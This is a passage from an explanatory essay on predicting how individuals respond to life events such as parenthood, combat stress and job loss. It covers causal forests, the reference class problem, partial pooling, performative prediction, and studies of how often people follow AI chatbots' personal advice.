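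As a substitute, Parnas and colleagues propose comparing different people who have the same characteristics. If each person in the imagined trial who underwent the event is paired at random with one who did not, the first is satisfied and the second dissatisfied in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 percent of pairs. Strong conditions must hold for that figure to equal the share of people who gain from the event. For example, the characteristics must include everything that makes one person's outcome better than another's. A survey of mothers is unlikely to meet these conditions.

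### How a causal forest finds groups that respond differently

Surveys record hundreds of characteristics, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will find some differences by chance. A causal forest is a machine-learning method that considers the characteristics together. It adapts the random forest, which sorts people into groups with similar outcomes, to find groups that the event affects differently.

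Suppose rich women's ratings average 8 and poor women's average 6, with or without children. An ordinary random forest would split the women by income because income predicts their ratings. A causal forest would split them by whether the partner shares the childcare, because a child raises ratings by 2 if the partner does and lowers them by 2 if not. It would not split them by income, since the average effect of a child is zero in both income groups.

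Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager (2024) explain the procedure in *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry*. The program first uses each person's recorded characteristics to predict their outcome and their chance of undergoing the event. It subtracts each prediction from what actually happened, which removes differences that those characteristics explain. It then takes a random subset of people, tries many ways of dividing them in two, and keeps the division whose two groups differ most in the event's effect. It divides each group again in the same way until it has many small groups, which form a tree.

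The program uses some of the people to choose the divisions and others to estimate the effect in each group. Otherwise, one unusually happy mother could both create a group and make its effect look large. The program repeats this process with other random subsets and combines the trees. Ana's estimate comes mostly from women who often end up in the same group as she does. The program can produce a separate number for every woman, but each number is still a conditional average effect.

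Like matching, the method works only if researchers have recorded the traits that matter, which no test of the data can confirm. It also requires that every kind of person has some chance of undergoing the event and some chance of avoiding it, which researchers can check.

Selection can also make people seem to differ in their response when they don't. Suppose that in cities, but not in villages, happier women are more likely to become mothers, and that nobody recorded their earlier happiness. A causal forest would estimate that motherhood has a more positive effect on happiness in cities, even if the true effect were the same everywhere.

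### Soldiers and laid-off workers

Sverdrup and colleagues applied the method to 2,542 American soldiers who had served in Afghanistan. Of the 1,000 who reported high combat stress, 96 had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) afterwards, compared with 36 of the 1,542 who reported low stress. After adjustment for 410 characteristics recorded before deployment, high stress raised the rate of PTSD by 6.3 percentage points.

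The researchers trained the forest on 60 percent of the soldiers and tested it on the rest. High stress made almost no difference among the quarter predicted to be least affected, but the increase was about 17 points, with a wide margin of error, among the fifth predicted to be most affected. The soldiers in that fifth tended to have had more anxiety and other symptoms before they left. Sverdrup and colleagues estimate that keeping 500 soldiers chosen using the forest away from high stress would prevent about 90 cases, as many as keeping away 1,300 chosen at random.

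Even in the most affected fifth, the increase was 17 points. If high combat stress protects nobody from PTSD, as the researchers assume, about five in six of these soldiers would have had the same diagnosis with or without it. The forest can identify a vulnerable group but not which of its soldiers combat would harm. The soldiers reported their combat stress after returning, and those with PTSD may have remembered more of it, which would exaggerate the effect.

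The selection problem is smaller in a study of job loss, because the workers lost their jobs when whole workplaces closed and had not chosen to leave. Athey, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, followed about 180,000 Swedes who lost their jobs in 21,000 closures, and matched each with three similar workers whose workplaces stayed open. Earnings fell by 24 percent on average in the following year and were still 8 percent lower after ten years.

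The researchers used a causal forest to rank the workers by predicted loss, training it on other workers each time. The tenth of workers with the largest predicted losses lost almost half their earnings, about eight times as much as the tenth with the smallest. Older and less educated workers lost more, as did people in routine jobs, manufacturing and sparsely populated areas. No single characteristic explained most of the variation. In nearly all of 80 groups defined by age and schooling, the forest identified a quarter of workers who lost more than 30 percent and a quarter who lost less than 15 percent. Among people who lost their jobs in the same closure, average losses ranged from 12 percent in the least vulnerable tenth to 40 percent in the most vulnerable.

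Although every tenth of displaced workers lost earnings on average, some individual workers may have gained. *Heterogeneous Effects of Job Displacement on Earnings* (2020), an American study, found an average loss of about 157 dollars a week but estimated that 42 percent of displaced workers earned more than they would have in their old jobs. To estimate individual effects, the study assumes that each worker would otherwise have kept the same rank in the earnings distribution, so it counts ordinary changes in a worker's earnings as effects of losing the job. For example, a worker who was about to move to a better-paid job anyway would count as having gained from the job loss. The average loss is therefore much better established than the 42 percent.

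Earnings are also not what Ana or Sela most wants to predict. Friehe and Pfeifer (2025) note that the loss of life satisfaction from unemployment differs between people too, depending on personal characteristics such as gender and on the local unemployment rate.

### Parents, patients and widows

The evidence on parenthood relies mostly on older methods. Galatzer-Levy, Mazursky and colleagues (2011) followed people from four years before their first child's birth until four years after it, and used a statistical model to sort their life satisfaction ratings into a few typical paths. Life satisfaction showed no long-term change for 84.2 percent, declined lastingly for 7.2 percent, and rose dramatically and stayed high for 4.3 percent. The largest group probably includes people with modest gains and losses, because the model assigns everyone to one of a few paths. The percentages also cover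 only people who became parents, so they aren't Ana's odds.

Some characteristics predict how people respond. Myrskylä and Margolis (2012), in *Happiness*, used British and German surveys that followed the same people over time, and found that age and socioeconomic position strongly affected how happiness changed around a birth. According to Western University's summary of Margolis's findings, people who had a first child between 35 and 49 gained most and stayed happier than before. Those who were 23 to 34 returned to their earlier level of happiness, or fell below it, within one or two years. The response also varied with family attitudes in Balbo and Arpino's British data, and fathers' gains lasted longer than mothers' in the German IVF study.

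Ana is 34, so waiting a few months would move her from the less favourable group to the more favourable one. A birthday can't make that much difference, so the effect presumably changes gradually with age. People who have a first child at 38 may also differ from younger parents in other ways, such as having had longer to be sure they wanted a child. Ana belongs to many groups, and deciding how narrowly to define the relevant one is a separate problem.

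For illness, *Cognitive heterogeneity, health dynamics, and subjective well-being across adulthood* uses a German panel to estimate how a person's life satisfaction changes after her health has been better than usual for her. The average slope was 0.054 points of satisfaction per point of self-rated health, but the standard deviation between people was 0.246. If the slopes follow a bell curve, about 41 percent of people have a slope below zero, so their satisfaction tends to be lower after better health than usual. Good health is unlikely to make so many people less satisfied. Some of the variation must come from other events in their lives, and the study measured an association, not a causal effect.

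In the same study, people whose health was a point better on average were 0.988 points more satisfied, about 18 times the change associated with an improvement in one person's own health. Someone who used the difference between healthy and unhealthy people to predict how a recovery would feel would greatly overestimate the gain in satisfaction.

Responses to bereavement can differ in size and duration. *Modelling non-linear personality change surrounding transitions*, a review of methods, uses life satisfaction around widowhood as an example. In one of its models, people can differ in their starting level, how much they change when their partner dies, and how quickly they adjust afterwards. One widow's satisfaction might therefore fall a long way and recover while another's falls a little and stays there, even if both have the same average over five years. Estimating such differences takes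 several ratings from each person before and after the death.

### How much of a life stays unexplained

The Fragile Families Challenge, an open contest whose results appeared in 2020, tested how well recorded characteristics predict individual lives. Its 160 teams used data on American children from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15. The usual score is R², the share of the variation between people that the predictions explain. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. According to *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), the best scores were about 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades, and lower for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.23, the typical error is only 12 percent smaller than if everyone were given the average.

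In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 484 outcomes from the same survey, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. R² was 0.62 for a teenager's height and 0.53 for household income, but the median was 0.01 for questions that the teenagers answered themselves. The complex models typically beat a model with a single predictor by only 0.01. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods, and consider it an open question how much newer ones, such as models pretrained on many tables of data, would improve the predictions.

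In a Dutch contest, 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child within three years, which is closer to Ana's decision (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict*). The best model using survey data was right about 91 percent of the people it predicted would have a child, but it identified only 66 percent of those who did. The contest's score, F1, combines these two figures into 0.76. A model that used only people's stated intentions scored 0.64, and one that used basic facts such as age, education and partnership scored 0.25. The best score using government records on about six million people was 0.59, and a fine-tuned language model did no better than older methods.

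Chance explains part of the remaining error. Sivak and colleagues simulated the randomness of conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure, and estimated that even someone who knew everyone's intentions, age and partnership status would score only 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey data. The contest took place in 2024, so newer AI models might come closer to those scores, but they could not predict the month in which a couple will conceive.

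These contests predicted events and circumstances, not how people respond to them. Responses are harder to predict in that nobody can observe an individual's true response and score the prediction against it. But they may also be easier to predict, because some errors cancel. If Ana is a gloomy person, she will give low ratings with or without a child, and a program without this information will overestimate both ratings by about the same amount. The difference between the ratings, which is what she needs for her choice, will then be about right.

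Asking people directly may also be less useful for predicting how they will respond to an event than for predicting whether they will experience it. Intentions were the best predictor of who would have a child, but in Tran and colleagues' German study, people's expectations did not predict who would gain most from having one.

### Whether anyone remains to compare

Paul and Healy doubt that researchers can compare people's outcomes after an event, Y(1), with their outcomes without it, Y(0), when the event changes people's core preferences. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups similar before the treatment, but Paul and Healy argue that researchers also assume the treated people keep the same core preferences. If a vampire's bite replaces those preferences, the treated group has become a new population, and the untreated humans are no longer a valid comparison group.

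An experiment would be worthless if an assistant pushed the subjects out of a side door and brought in strangers to answer the final questions. On one view, becoming a parent or seeing combat may similarly put a new psychological self in the same body.

A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog replied to Paul and Healy that a control group is meant to show what the treated people would have been like later without the treatment, so the groups need to match only at the start, not after the treatment. Everyone changes over time anyway, including the people in the control group. Another commenter asked exactly which quantity researchers could no longer estimate. Paul answered elsewhere in the discussion that the argument is about how the evidence leaves the causal mechanism open.

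The commenter is right about the average effect. The vampires hold their views because of the bite, whereas the strangers who came through the side door would have held theirs whatever the treatment was. The difference between vampires and humans is therefore an effect of the bite, even if the effect is on what people are like. The objection also doesn't undermine the studies of earnings or PTSD, because a krona is worth as much to a changed person as to an unchanged one, and doctors can apply the same diagnostic criteria to both.

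The objection does limit how researchers may form groups. Ana can ask how motherhood affected women who cared about their careers before they had children. She can't learn the effect by comparing mothers and childless women who care about their careers now, because motherhood may have changed which mothers care about them. Researchers avoid this problem by grouping people only by characteristics recorded before the event, as both causal-forest studies did. The objection also applies to satisfaction ratings as a measure of benefit, since a mother and a childless woman may judge their satisfaction by different standards.

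The reply also does not refute Paul and Healy's other point, that data cannot show whether an event revealed a person's preferences or replaced them. They consider testing students for selfishness, dividing them into selfish, average and unselfish groups, and then randomly assigning students within each group to an economics course. This would show how the effect differs between the groups, but if selfishness increased in any of them, the course could still have either revealed the students' preferences or replaced them. Nobody knows how to tell in advance which students have a hidden preference that the course could reveal.

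Differences in response can still make one explanation more plausible. If a preference appeared after the event only in people who had already shown some sign of it, that would favour revelation. If everyone ended up with the same preference whatever they had valued before, as Paul and Healy's vampires did, that would favour replacement. To test this for parenthood, researchers would have to ask childless people what they care about most, and ask them again after some had become parents.

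## Choosing the group with which a person is compared

Parents respond differently to a first child, so a prediction for Ana depends on which group of parents' responses are averaged. Statisticians call this group the reference class. Ana lives with her partner but isn't married. Suppose researchers have removed selection bias and estimated how much a first child changes life satisfaction, on the scale from 0 to 10, in four classes that would include her.

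| Class | Parents in the data | Average change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parents | 20,000 | +0.3 | 0.03 |
| Nurses | 900 | +0.2 | 0.13 |
| Unmarried women in their mid-thirties | 600 | 0.0 | 0.16 |
| Unmarried nurses in their mid-thirties | 40 | −0.4 | 0.62 |

All four averages can be correct, yet they disagree about whether Ana should expect to gain or lose.

### The reference class problem

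The logician John Venn described the reference class problem in the nineteenth century, and the twentieth-century philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave it its name. Venn's example was the life expectancy of John Smith, who is an Englishman but also comes from a particular part of England and lives in a particular province.

Roth and Tolbert (2025) discuss an extreme case in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid to get in. Nine of the 10 former boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian former boy scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 percent if he is compared with all the spectators, 10 percent if he is compared with the former scouts and 33 percent if he is compared with the Canadians. There are no figures for Canadian former scouts, because Alfred is the only one there.

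Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that every account of probability meant to guide belief runs into this problem, so Ana can't avoid it by asking for her own probability instead of a group's. If a probability is a frequency, someone has to choose the group in which it is measured, and if it is a degree of belief, someone has to choose which frequencies should inform it. Comparing Ana only with people exactly like her wouldn't help either, because no such people exist.

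### The narrowest class with enough data

Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, gives the example of Roland, an Austrian man. If 27.3 percent of Austrian men smoke, the chance that Roland smokes is 27.3 percent. But if Roland is 32 and 35.7 percent of 32-year-old Austrian men smoke, the chance is 35.7 percent.

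Narrower comparison groups are better in principle. In *Social Choice with Partial Knowledge of Treatment Response*, Manski (2005) considers a planner who knows exactly how each kind of person responds to each option and wants the best average outcome. Using more characteristics can never make that planner's choices worse. Suppose half of all women would gain 0.6 points from having a child and the other half would lose 0.4. Giving everyone the same advice would yield an average gain of at most 0.1 points. Advising each half separately would yield 0.3, because the second half would avoid the loss.

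Real advisers have only samples. If the 40 unmarried nurses' changes typically differ by about 2 points, their true average could be anywhere from −1.0 to +0.2. Reichenbach's rule doesn't specify how many parents are enough. If 30 are enough, Ana's prediction is −0.4. If she needs 100, she must use a broader class, and the rule gives no way to choose between nurses and unmarried women because neither class contains the other. In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn argues against the usual view that no conclusion follows in such a case.

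One simple way to make a prediction for someone who belongs to two groups is to add up the differences. Parents in general gain 0.3, nurses gain 0.1 less than that, and unmarried women in their mid-thirties gain 0.3 less. If the two differences are independent, someone in both groups should expect 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1. They may not be independent, since being unmarried might matter more to a nurse who works nights.

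The philosophers Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng proposed a different rule, under which Ana should use the broad class if its range falls within the narrow class's range, and the narrow class otherwise. Wallmann objects that a tiny change in the data can completely change the answer. The range for the 40 nurses is −1.0 to +0.22, which excludes the +0.3 average for all parents, so Ana would use the nurses' range as her prediction. If the average for all parents had been +0.15, she would have used that instead.

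### Giving the small group part of the weight

Partial pooling avoids such jumps by using both classes:

estimate = w × small group's average + (1 − w) × overall average, where w = n / (n + k).

Here n is the size of the small group, and k is the variance within groups divided by the variance between them. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a variance of 4 within groups means that members typically differ from their group's average by 2 points, and a variance of 0.25 between groups means that the groups' true averages typically differ from the overall average by half a point. Then k is 4/0.25 = 16, so a group's own average gets half the weight once the group has 16 members. With 40 members, w is 40/56 = 0.71, and Ana's estimate is 0.71 × (−0.4) + 0.29 × 0.3 = −0.20.

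Other variances give other answers:

| Variance within groups | Variance between groups | k | Weight on the 40 nurses | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.91 | −0.34 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 16 | 0.71 | −0.20 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 36 | 0.53 | −0.07 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 80 | 0.33 | +0.07 |

The estimate becomes positive once k exceeds about 53. If people vary a lot but groups vary little, the nurses' loss is probably bad luck in a small sample. Insurers face the same question when they decide how much a customer's own claims should affect the premium, and *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter in an actuarial textbook, explains how to answer it with the same two variances.

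An adviser with data on many groups can estimate both variances. *Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) explains the method using schools' effects on test scores. Sampling noise makes the groups' measured averages vary more than their true averages, so the method subtracts the variance due to noise. If many groups of 40 parents had averages with a variance of 0.35, noise would account for 4/40 = 0.10, leaving 0.25. With four or five groups, this calculation is very unreliable, and the adviser's assumption about k may determine whether Ana is told to expect a gain or a loss.

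The adviser also chooses the average towards which to pull the nurses' result. The −0.1 obtained by adding up differences is a better target than +0.3 because it allows for Ana's job and marital status. Groups should differ less from a target that fits them better. If the remaining variance between groups is 0.1, then k is 40, the weight is one half, and the estimate is −0.25.

Pooling is designed to be accurate across all groups taken together, which can make estimates for unusual groups less accurate. *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) describes 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and got a hit 26.5 percent of the time on average. Pooled forecasts moved every player's early average most of the way towards that figure. Over the rest of the season, their total squared error was less than a third of the error from using each player's own early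 average.

Efron worries about Roberto Clemente, a star who hit 40.0 percent early in the season. The pooled forecast for him was 29.4 percent, but he hit 34.6 percent over the rest of it. Fans already knew that he was exceptional, and the calculation left that out. Even so, the pooled forecast was slightly more accurate than his early record, missing by 5.2 points rather than 5.4. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, a 2025 paper, traces attempts to protect such cases back to Efron and Carl Morris, who in 1972 devised estimates that limit how far a person's forecast is pulled toward the group average.

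Hull and Kolesár work out how far a group's true average must be from the overall average before pooling makes the group's estimate worse. For a group of 40, with a variance of 4 within groups and 0.25 between them, the threshold is 0.77 points. If the groups' true averages follow a bell curve, about one group in eight is farther away than that. Unmarried nurses would be one of these groups if their true average were below −0.47, which is possible given the data.

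### Which characteristics belong in the class

A characteristic helps Ana choose only if it could change which option is better for her. This follows from Manski's analysis of the planner. If nurses gain 0.2 points and teachers gain 0.4, an adviser guided by satisfaction would give both the same advice. Most surveys include age, job and marital status because they are easy to record, but these may not distinguish people who gain from people who lose.

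Roth and Tolbert describe a case in which someone relied on the wrong characteristic. At a Washington club where most of the attendants were black and few members were, a white woman handed the historian John Hope Franklin her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was a member. All the attendants wore uniforms, so his clothes were much better evidence than his race of whether he worked there. For a prospective mother, the more informative characteristic may be whether her partner will get up at night, which surveys seldom ask before a birth.

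Researchers could also choose the comparison group by people's present values. Views of family life predicted which British mothers gained in Balbo and Arpino's study, but expectations of parenthood did not predict which German parents gained in Tran and colleagues' study. Researchers therefore have to test each kind of value instead of assuming that values are always more informative than demographics.

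Villiger argues that personal data can only narrow the comparison group. A program might have data on how many baby videos Ana watches, but to use it the program needs a generalisation drawn from other people, such as "people who watch more of them value parenthood more". The same applies to a P4, the language model trained on a patient's own writing. Villiger concludes that a prediction rests either on the group's values concerning parenthood or on Ana's own values concerning other things. He is right about where the information comes from, but a prediction can combine the two kinds. Collaborative filtering does this by using Ana's ratings of other things to determine which parents' ratings count most.

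Marital status, like caring about a career, should count only as it stood before the birth. If researchers classified the 40 nurses by their marital status five years later, the class would include women whose marriages had broken up since the birth and leave out couples like Ana and her partner who had since married. Divorce could then account for part of the class's average loss of 0.4.

The time and place of a birth matter too. People who had a child in 1990 had different leave, childcare and working hours from people who have one in 2026. An adviser can't ignore the older group, because only parents of children born in 2008 or earlier can report what life is like once a child is 18. If changes since 1990 typically shift the average effect by 0.3 points up or down, an estimate from even 10,000 parents from 1990 has an error with a variance of about 0.09. With a variance of 4 within groups,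 44 parents from 2026 would be equally informative (4/44 = 0.09). Parents from another culture can be even less informative, since Cetre and colleagues found that the difference in satisfaction between parents and other people changes sign between poor and rich countries.

Pooling has the greatest effect on groups with little data. If Ana belonged to an immigrant community with three mothers in the survey, who lost 1 point on average, their average would get a weight of 3/19 = 0.16 and her estimate would be +0.09, which mostly reflects the majority. Pulling the three mothers' average towards that of other immigrant mothers would be better, if there were enough of them.

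Hull and Kolesár show that pooling is sure to improve average accuracy if no group is very unusual, or if the most unusual groups aren't also the ones with the noisiest estimates. Their data on North Carolina middle schools don't meet the second condition, because the estimates for the weakest schools were noisier. Pooling may also give poor predictions for a community that is both small and unlike the majority, and the only real remedy is to collect more reports from its members.

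### Who should choose

Some of these choices are value judgements. Manski notes that a planner may not be allowed to use race or gender, even where they would improve the prediction. An adviser also has to decide whether it is worse to encourage someone the experience will harm or to discourage someone it would benefit, and how much accuracy to give up for unusual people in order to make predictions more accurate overall.

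The designer of a system can make these choices before seeing anyone's result and test them on data, which prevents anyone from adjusting the group to suit a particular answer. But the user may never learn what the designer chose. For example, refugees placed by the Dutch version of GeoMatch had no obvious way to know that its training data left out people who had moved away.

Leaving the choice to an algorithm doesn't remove the problem. Roth and Tolbert point out that training a model is a way of grouping people automatically, and that equally accurate models often disagree about individuals. They offer a way to reduce such disagreements. Suppose two programs predict how 200 mothers will rate their lives, one averaging 7.8 and the other 7.2. If the mothers' actual average is 7.3, the first program's predictions are on average 0.5 too high for them, and its designers can correct it. Repeating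 this wherever the programs differ makes both more accurate, until large disagreements are rare. The method requires outcomes from a sizeable group, so it can't settle a disagreement about Ana alone.

A label such as "accurate for nurses" would not settle which group to use either. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that a score's accuracy for one group doesn't show what the score means for a member of that group, because that person also belongs to many other groups. A program could be right on average for nurses and for unmarried women but wrong for unmarried nurses. Only a perfect program would be right for every possible group, since the people it gets wrong are themselves a group.

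Ana should perhaps choose her own comparison group, because she knows things about herself that no survey records. But she might pick the group that gives the answer she wants. Ten traits that she can include or leave out produce 1,024 possible groups, and results from the small ones will vary widely by chance. She could limit this risk by naming the three or four traits she considers most important before she sees any results.

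An adviser could then show Ana several classes at once, as in the first table, with the pooled estimate beside them. This would be more honest than a single number, but she might misread it. In Walsh and Ayton's experiments, people gave a report from a thousand sufferers no more weight than one from ten. If Ana does the same, she will treat the average of 40 nurses as no less reliable than the average of 20,000 parents, and may be needlessly alarmed by the −0.4. Those experiments didn't test displays of conflicting classes, so an adviser should first check whether prospective parents shown the display can say which row is least certain.

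Showing how many people gain or lose satisfaction might prevent some of the alarm. If individual changes follow a bell curve with the variances used above, about 44 in 100 parents lose satisfaction according to the figures for all parents, and about 54 in 100 according to the pooled estimate for unmarried nurses. Switching from the first group to the second changes Ana's predicted average from a gain to a loss, but her chance of losing satisfaction is close to even on both estimates.

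## How advice changes who undergoes an experience and what the data show

The stability premise of the imputation argument is that acting on a prediction does not make it false. Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of Ana's life as a mother may change whether she has a child, what she expects and how she prepares. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. Acting on a prediction can also make it false, as when an app predicts a traffic jam and enough drivers avoid the road to prevent it.

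### Accurate forecasts that leave people worse off

Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining their models. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show where this can lead, and the same calculation works for motherhood. Suppose that 30 percent of women of a certain kind would be content as mothers if nobody gave them a forecast. Suppose also that a discouraging forecast makes them less confident, so the share who end up content falls by 1 point for every 5 points the forecast is below 50 percent. A forecast of 30 percent then brings the share down to 26 percent. The company retrains the program, which now forecasts 26 percent, and the share falls to about 25 percent. Further retraining settles at 25 percent, where the forecast matches the result.

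Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable. It is the best forecast for the data that result from its use, so retraining leaves it unchanged. But 5 in every 100 women are discontented because of the forecast, and the data show no sign of a problem.

Choosing the forecast whose error is smallest once people have reacted to it makes matters worse. In this example, that forecast is 17 percent, and 23 percent of the women end up content. Its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because outcomes that mostly go one way are easier to predict. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning a pattern from steering people towards one, and a program that chose its forecast this way would be steering. A forecast of 100 percent would leave the most women content, but it would be badly wrong, since only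 40 percent would be.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a program can always find forecasts that match, on average, the outcomes they bring about, but shows that these forecasts may be useless. If half of the women who hear "50 percent" go on to have the predicted outcome, a program that gives every woman that forecast is accurate but doesn't show which women are more likely to have that outcome.

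A model's predictions can be accurate even when using them harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer. It uses a program to predict who will live longest and treats only those patients, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most. Those patients, who were already predicted to die sooner, now die sooner still, so the program separates long from short survivors even better than before.

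Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple version of this setting, that if a program's predictions match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, the program has changed nothing and is useless for decisions. Their result covers programs that make one prediction per patient. If an adviser forecasts Ana's life both with and without a child, the two forecasts could be accurate before and after she hears them and still help her choose.

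### A wrong forecast that no data correct

Suppose that every year a program advises 1,000 nurses and 1,000 teachers who are undecided about having a child, and they all do what it recommends. It recommends having a child whenever it predicts a gain in life satisfaction. It starts with reports from only 40 mothers in each profession, and by chance both samples lead it to the wrong recommendation.

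| | True average effect of a child | First estimate | Estimate after the first new reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Teachers | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.38 |

The program asks mothers for a rating five years after the birth. By the time the first 1,000 teachers answer, about 5,000 have had children on its advice and lost an average of 0.4 points. These first reports correct the estimate, and the program stops recommending children to teachers. None of the nurses has a child, so the program gets no reports that would reveal its mistake, and its estimate for them stays at −0.2. After 20 years, 20,000 nurses have missed an average gain of 0.4 points.

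People who avoid options that seem bad don't find out when one of them is good, though they do find out when an option that seemed good is bad. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either.

Retraining can increase the error. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example that amounts to a lender whose applicants would all repay. The lender's very simple model can raise one group's score only by lowering the other's. Trained on full data, it would score both groups equally. But the lender accepts only the smaller group, a tenth of the applicants, and sees them all repay. Retraining on those loans lowers the larger group's score as far as the model allows.

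The asymmetry between nurses and teachers depends on several conditions, one of which is that almost everyone follows the advice. If 200 nurses in the first year had children anyway and gained 0.4 on average, their reports would bring the estimate to +0.3. That estimate might be too high, because women who ignore a discouraging forecast are probably keener on children than those who follow it. Denrell shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that some bias can remain even when people still try the underrated option, but less often.

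The program must also have no other source of data, such as a national survey, which would include nurses who never used it. Partial pooling with other parents' reports helps less. With the variances used earlier and an overall average of +0.3, it would raise the nurses' estimate only to −0.06, and the program would still advise against having a child.

For a false prediction of loss to last, the error must also concern life as a mother. If the program predicts a loss for nurses because it overestimates how satisfied they would be without children, the ratings of childless nurses would expose the mistake. The program could also predict a false gain for teachers because it underestimates their satisfaction without children. If all the teachers then have children, there will be no ratings from childless teachers to correct the estimate, so a false gain can last as long as a false loss.

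Finally, people who are disappointed must notice and report it. *Expectations do not need to be accurate to be maintained*, a study of educational expectations, cites earlier research showing that people revise their expectations more after good surprises than after bad ones. So a teacher who expected to gain from motherhood may judge that she did. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) gave laboratory participants two identical options and misleading early evidence that one was better. Participants' choices showed signs of a lasting bias when they were trying to avoid something unpleasant, a situation like that of someone who fears a bad outcome.

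### Four ways that advice changes results

In the loop, advice changes who has a child but not how any woman would respond to having one. A forecast for Ana can therefore stay true while distorting the data behind later forecasts. Even good advice can do this. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, if the advice were perfect, all 600 who would gain from having children would have them, and the 400 who would lose would not. Parents would then report an average gain of 1 point instead of 0.69, and a program that forecast this average for everyone would mislead people like the 400.

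Advice can also change how satisfied people are by changing what they expect, as it did for the discouraged women. Tran and colleagues' German study offers weak evidence that this effect is small for parents, because the rise in satisfaction with family life after a birth didn't depend on what people had expected. But those people had formed their own expectations, and a program's forecast presented as tailored to them might have a stronger effect. Researchers could test this by showing the forecast to a random half of a group of women who are already pregnant and comparing the two halves' ratings later.

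A forecast may also change a person's preferences to match it. If a program tells Ana that she will come to care more about family than work, she might turn down a promotion and spend more time with her nephew, and come to care more about family as a result. The forecast would then be right partly because she had heard it. Perdomo and colleagues mention that recommendations shape preferences as well as respond to them. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Some of the chatbots were personalised using a survey or earlier conversations. Several changes, such as feeling closer to the AI, came mainly from repeated use and not from personalisation. The study measured attitudes to AI and to advice, not what people cared about most, and five days is too short to tell whether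 years of forecasts would change that.

Lastly, advice can change the experience itself if enough people act on it. Suppose a small Canadian city has 50 jobs a year for accountants, 200 accountants like Tiago are considering moving there, and the share who move equals the forecast chance of finding work. A forecast of 90 percent brings 180 accountants, and only 28 percent of them find work. The program retrains on that result and forecasts 28 percent, so 56 accountants come and 90 percent of them find work. The forecast keeps alternating between these two figures as long as the program retrains this way.

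Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee that retraining settles down does not apply here, because it requires that a small change in the forecast has only a limited effect on the outcome. If the program instead moved its forecast only halfway towards each new result, it would go from 90 percent to 59, then 51, then 50. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of programs that learn step by step always reaches a stable point. The stable forecast of 50 percent is accurate, but it brings 100 accountants to the city for 50 jobs, so half of them move without getting one.

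### How many people ask AI, and whether they follow the answer

These effects matter more as more people ask the same few systems. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations with its chatbot from March and April 2026. In about 6 percent, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of those conversations, 27 percent concerned health, 26 percent careers, 12 percent relationships and 11 percent money. Questions ranged from whether to take a job to whether to move halfway across the world. At most a quarter of US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they use chatbots for medical advice. These figures don't show how many people ask whether to have a child or emigrate. Anthropic also notes that transcripts can't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

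*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with 2,302 participants in Britain. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the first group said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group. The share was 77.7 percent when the chatbot had personal details about the user and 73.6 percent when it did not. More than 60 percent of people followed its advice even when automated graders had rated it high-stakes.

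Participants reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, and most of the issues were fairly minor. The control group's advice came from a chat about hobbies, and 59.5 percent reported following it, so some of the advice must have been easy to follow. The result doesn't mean that three in four people would have a child because a chatbot recommended it. If even a quarter of people ignored advice not to have a child, some of the nurses would have children anyway, and their reports would correct the error.

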